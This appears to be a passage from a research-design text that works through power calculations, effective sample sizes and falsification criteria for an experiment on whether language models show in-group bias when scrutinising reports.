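### How many trials and how many models?

The average in-group effect that Soffer and colleagues found, a rise from 13.3% to 16.7%, is a useful guide to how small an effect the experiment should be able to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference this large at the 5% significance level, the number of independent trials in each condition is

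n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

With p₁ = 0.133 and p₂ = 0.167, this becomes

n = 7.84 × (0.115 + 0.139) ÷ 0.034² ≈ 1,700

Asking the same questions in both conditions can considerably reduce the number of questions needed, because the experimenter can compare answers question by question. About 340 questions are enough if answers differ between conditions on only 5% of them, but about 1,000 are needed if answers differ on 15%, partly through randomness.

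Repeating a question is much less useful than asking a new one. If an experimenter asks 340 questions five times each, and the repeated answers have a correlation of 0.5, the 1,700 trials are worth 1,700 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 570 independent ones. With the randomness turned off, as in the experiments by Soffer and colleagues, the five answers would normally be identical, so the trials would be worth only 340.

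Interactions take more data to detect. The experiment would need about 3,500 independent trials in each of four combinations of model and context to detect a 3.4-point difference between the induced effects in two models, and about 14,000 in each to detect a difference half as large.

Running more trials on one model can't show what happens in others. Soffer and colleagues planned 100 trials for each of nine tasks and 12 models, or 10,800 in the neutral condition alone. With that many independent trials in each of two conditions, the margin of error would be about 1 percentage point. Their interval for the in-group effect is wider, from 0.6 to 6.3 points (a margin of almost 3), because they correctly treated the 12 models, not the individual trials, as the observations.

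That interval implies that the effect's standard deviation across models was about 4.5 points. A study of 12 models would then have roughly a two-in-three chance of detecting an average effect of 3.5 points, and it would need about 16 models for an 80% chance. These figures assume that the models are independent, so a study would need more if some of them share developers or training text.

### What would count against the hypothesis?

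The clearest evidence against motivated reasoning would be a scrutiny gap that stays the same whichever group stands to gain, in models that can correctly identify that group. A nonsignificant result is not enough, since small experiments often miss real effects. Chen instead used an equivalence test, which determines whether the data rule out any effect larger than a chosen limit (1 point out of 10 in that study). Ruling out a difference of more than 2 percentage points in answers, at an acceptance rate of about 13%, would take roughly 4,900 independent trials per condition.

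A gap that doesn't reverse when the model switches groups would also count against induced bias. If a model judged the supporting report more leniently whenever Blue stood to gain, even when the model belonged to Green, it would be favouring Blue rather than its own group. If the gap were just as large when the colours labelled folders instead of groups, group membership would not explain it.

The claim that the effect holds across models can be wrong independently of the other claims, even if the average effect is above zero. It would be wrong if b₁ came from a few susceptible models while others showed no effect within the chosen limit, or if the effect changed direction between architectures trained on the same text.

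The experimenter should choose these limits, the wordings and the main measure before collecting data. With six controls, several wordings and a dozen models, some combination will look significant by chance. Chen corrected for 1,115 tests, and Hu and colleagues divided the usual 5% threshold by 112. A single main test, on induced scrutiny averaged over all models and wordings, would avoid much of this.

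Even a positive result on that test would not rule out obedience to an assigned role, because a model could play a loyal member of Blue without being told the hypothesis. The experimenter should therefore also ask the model to set its group aside and rate the same reports again. If the gap in ratings disappears, that suggests the model was playing a role.
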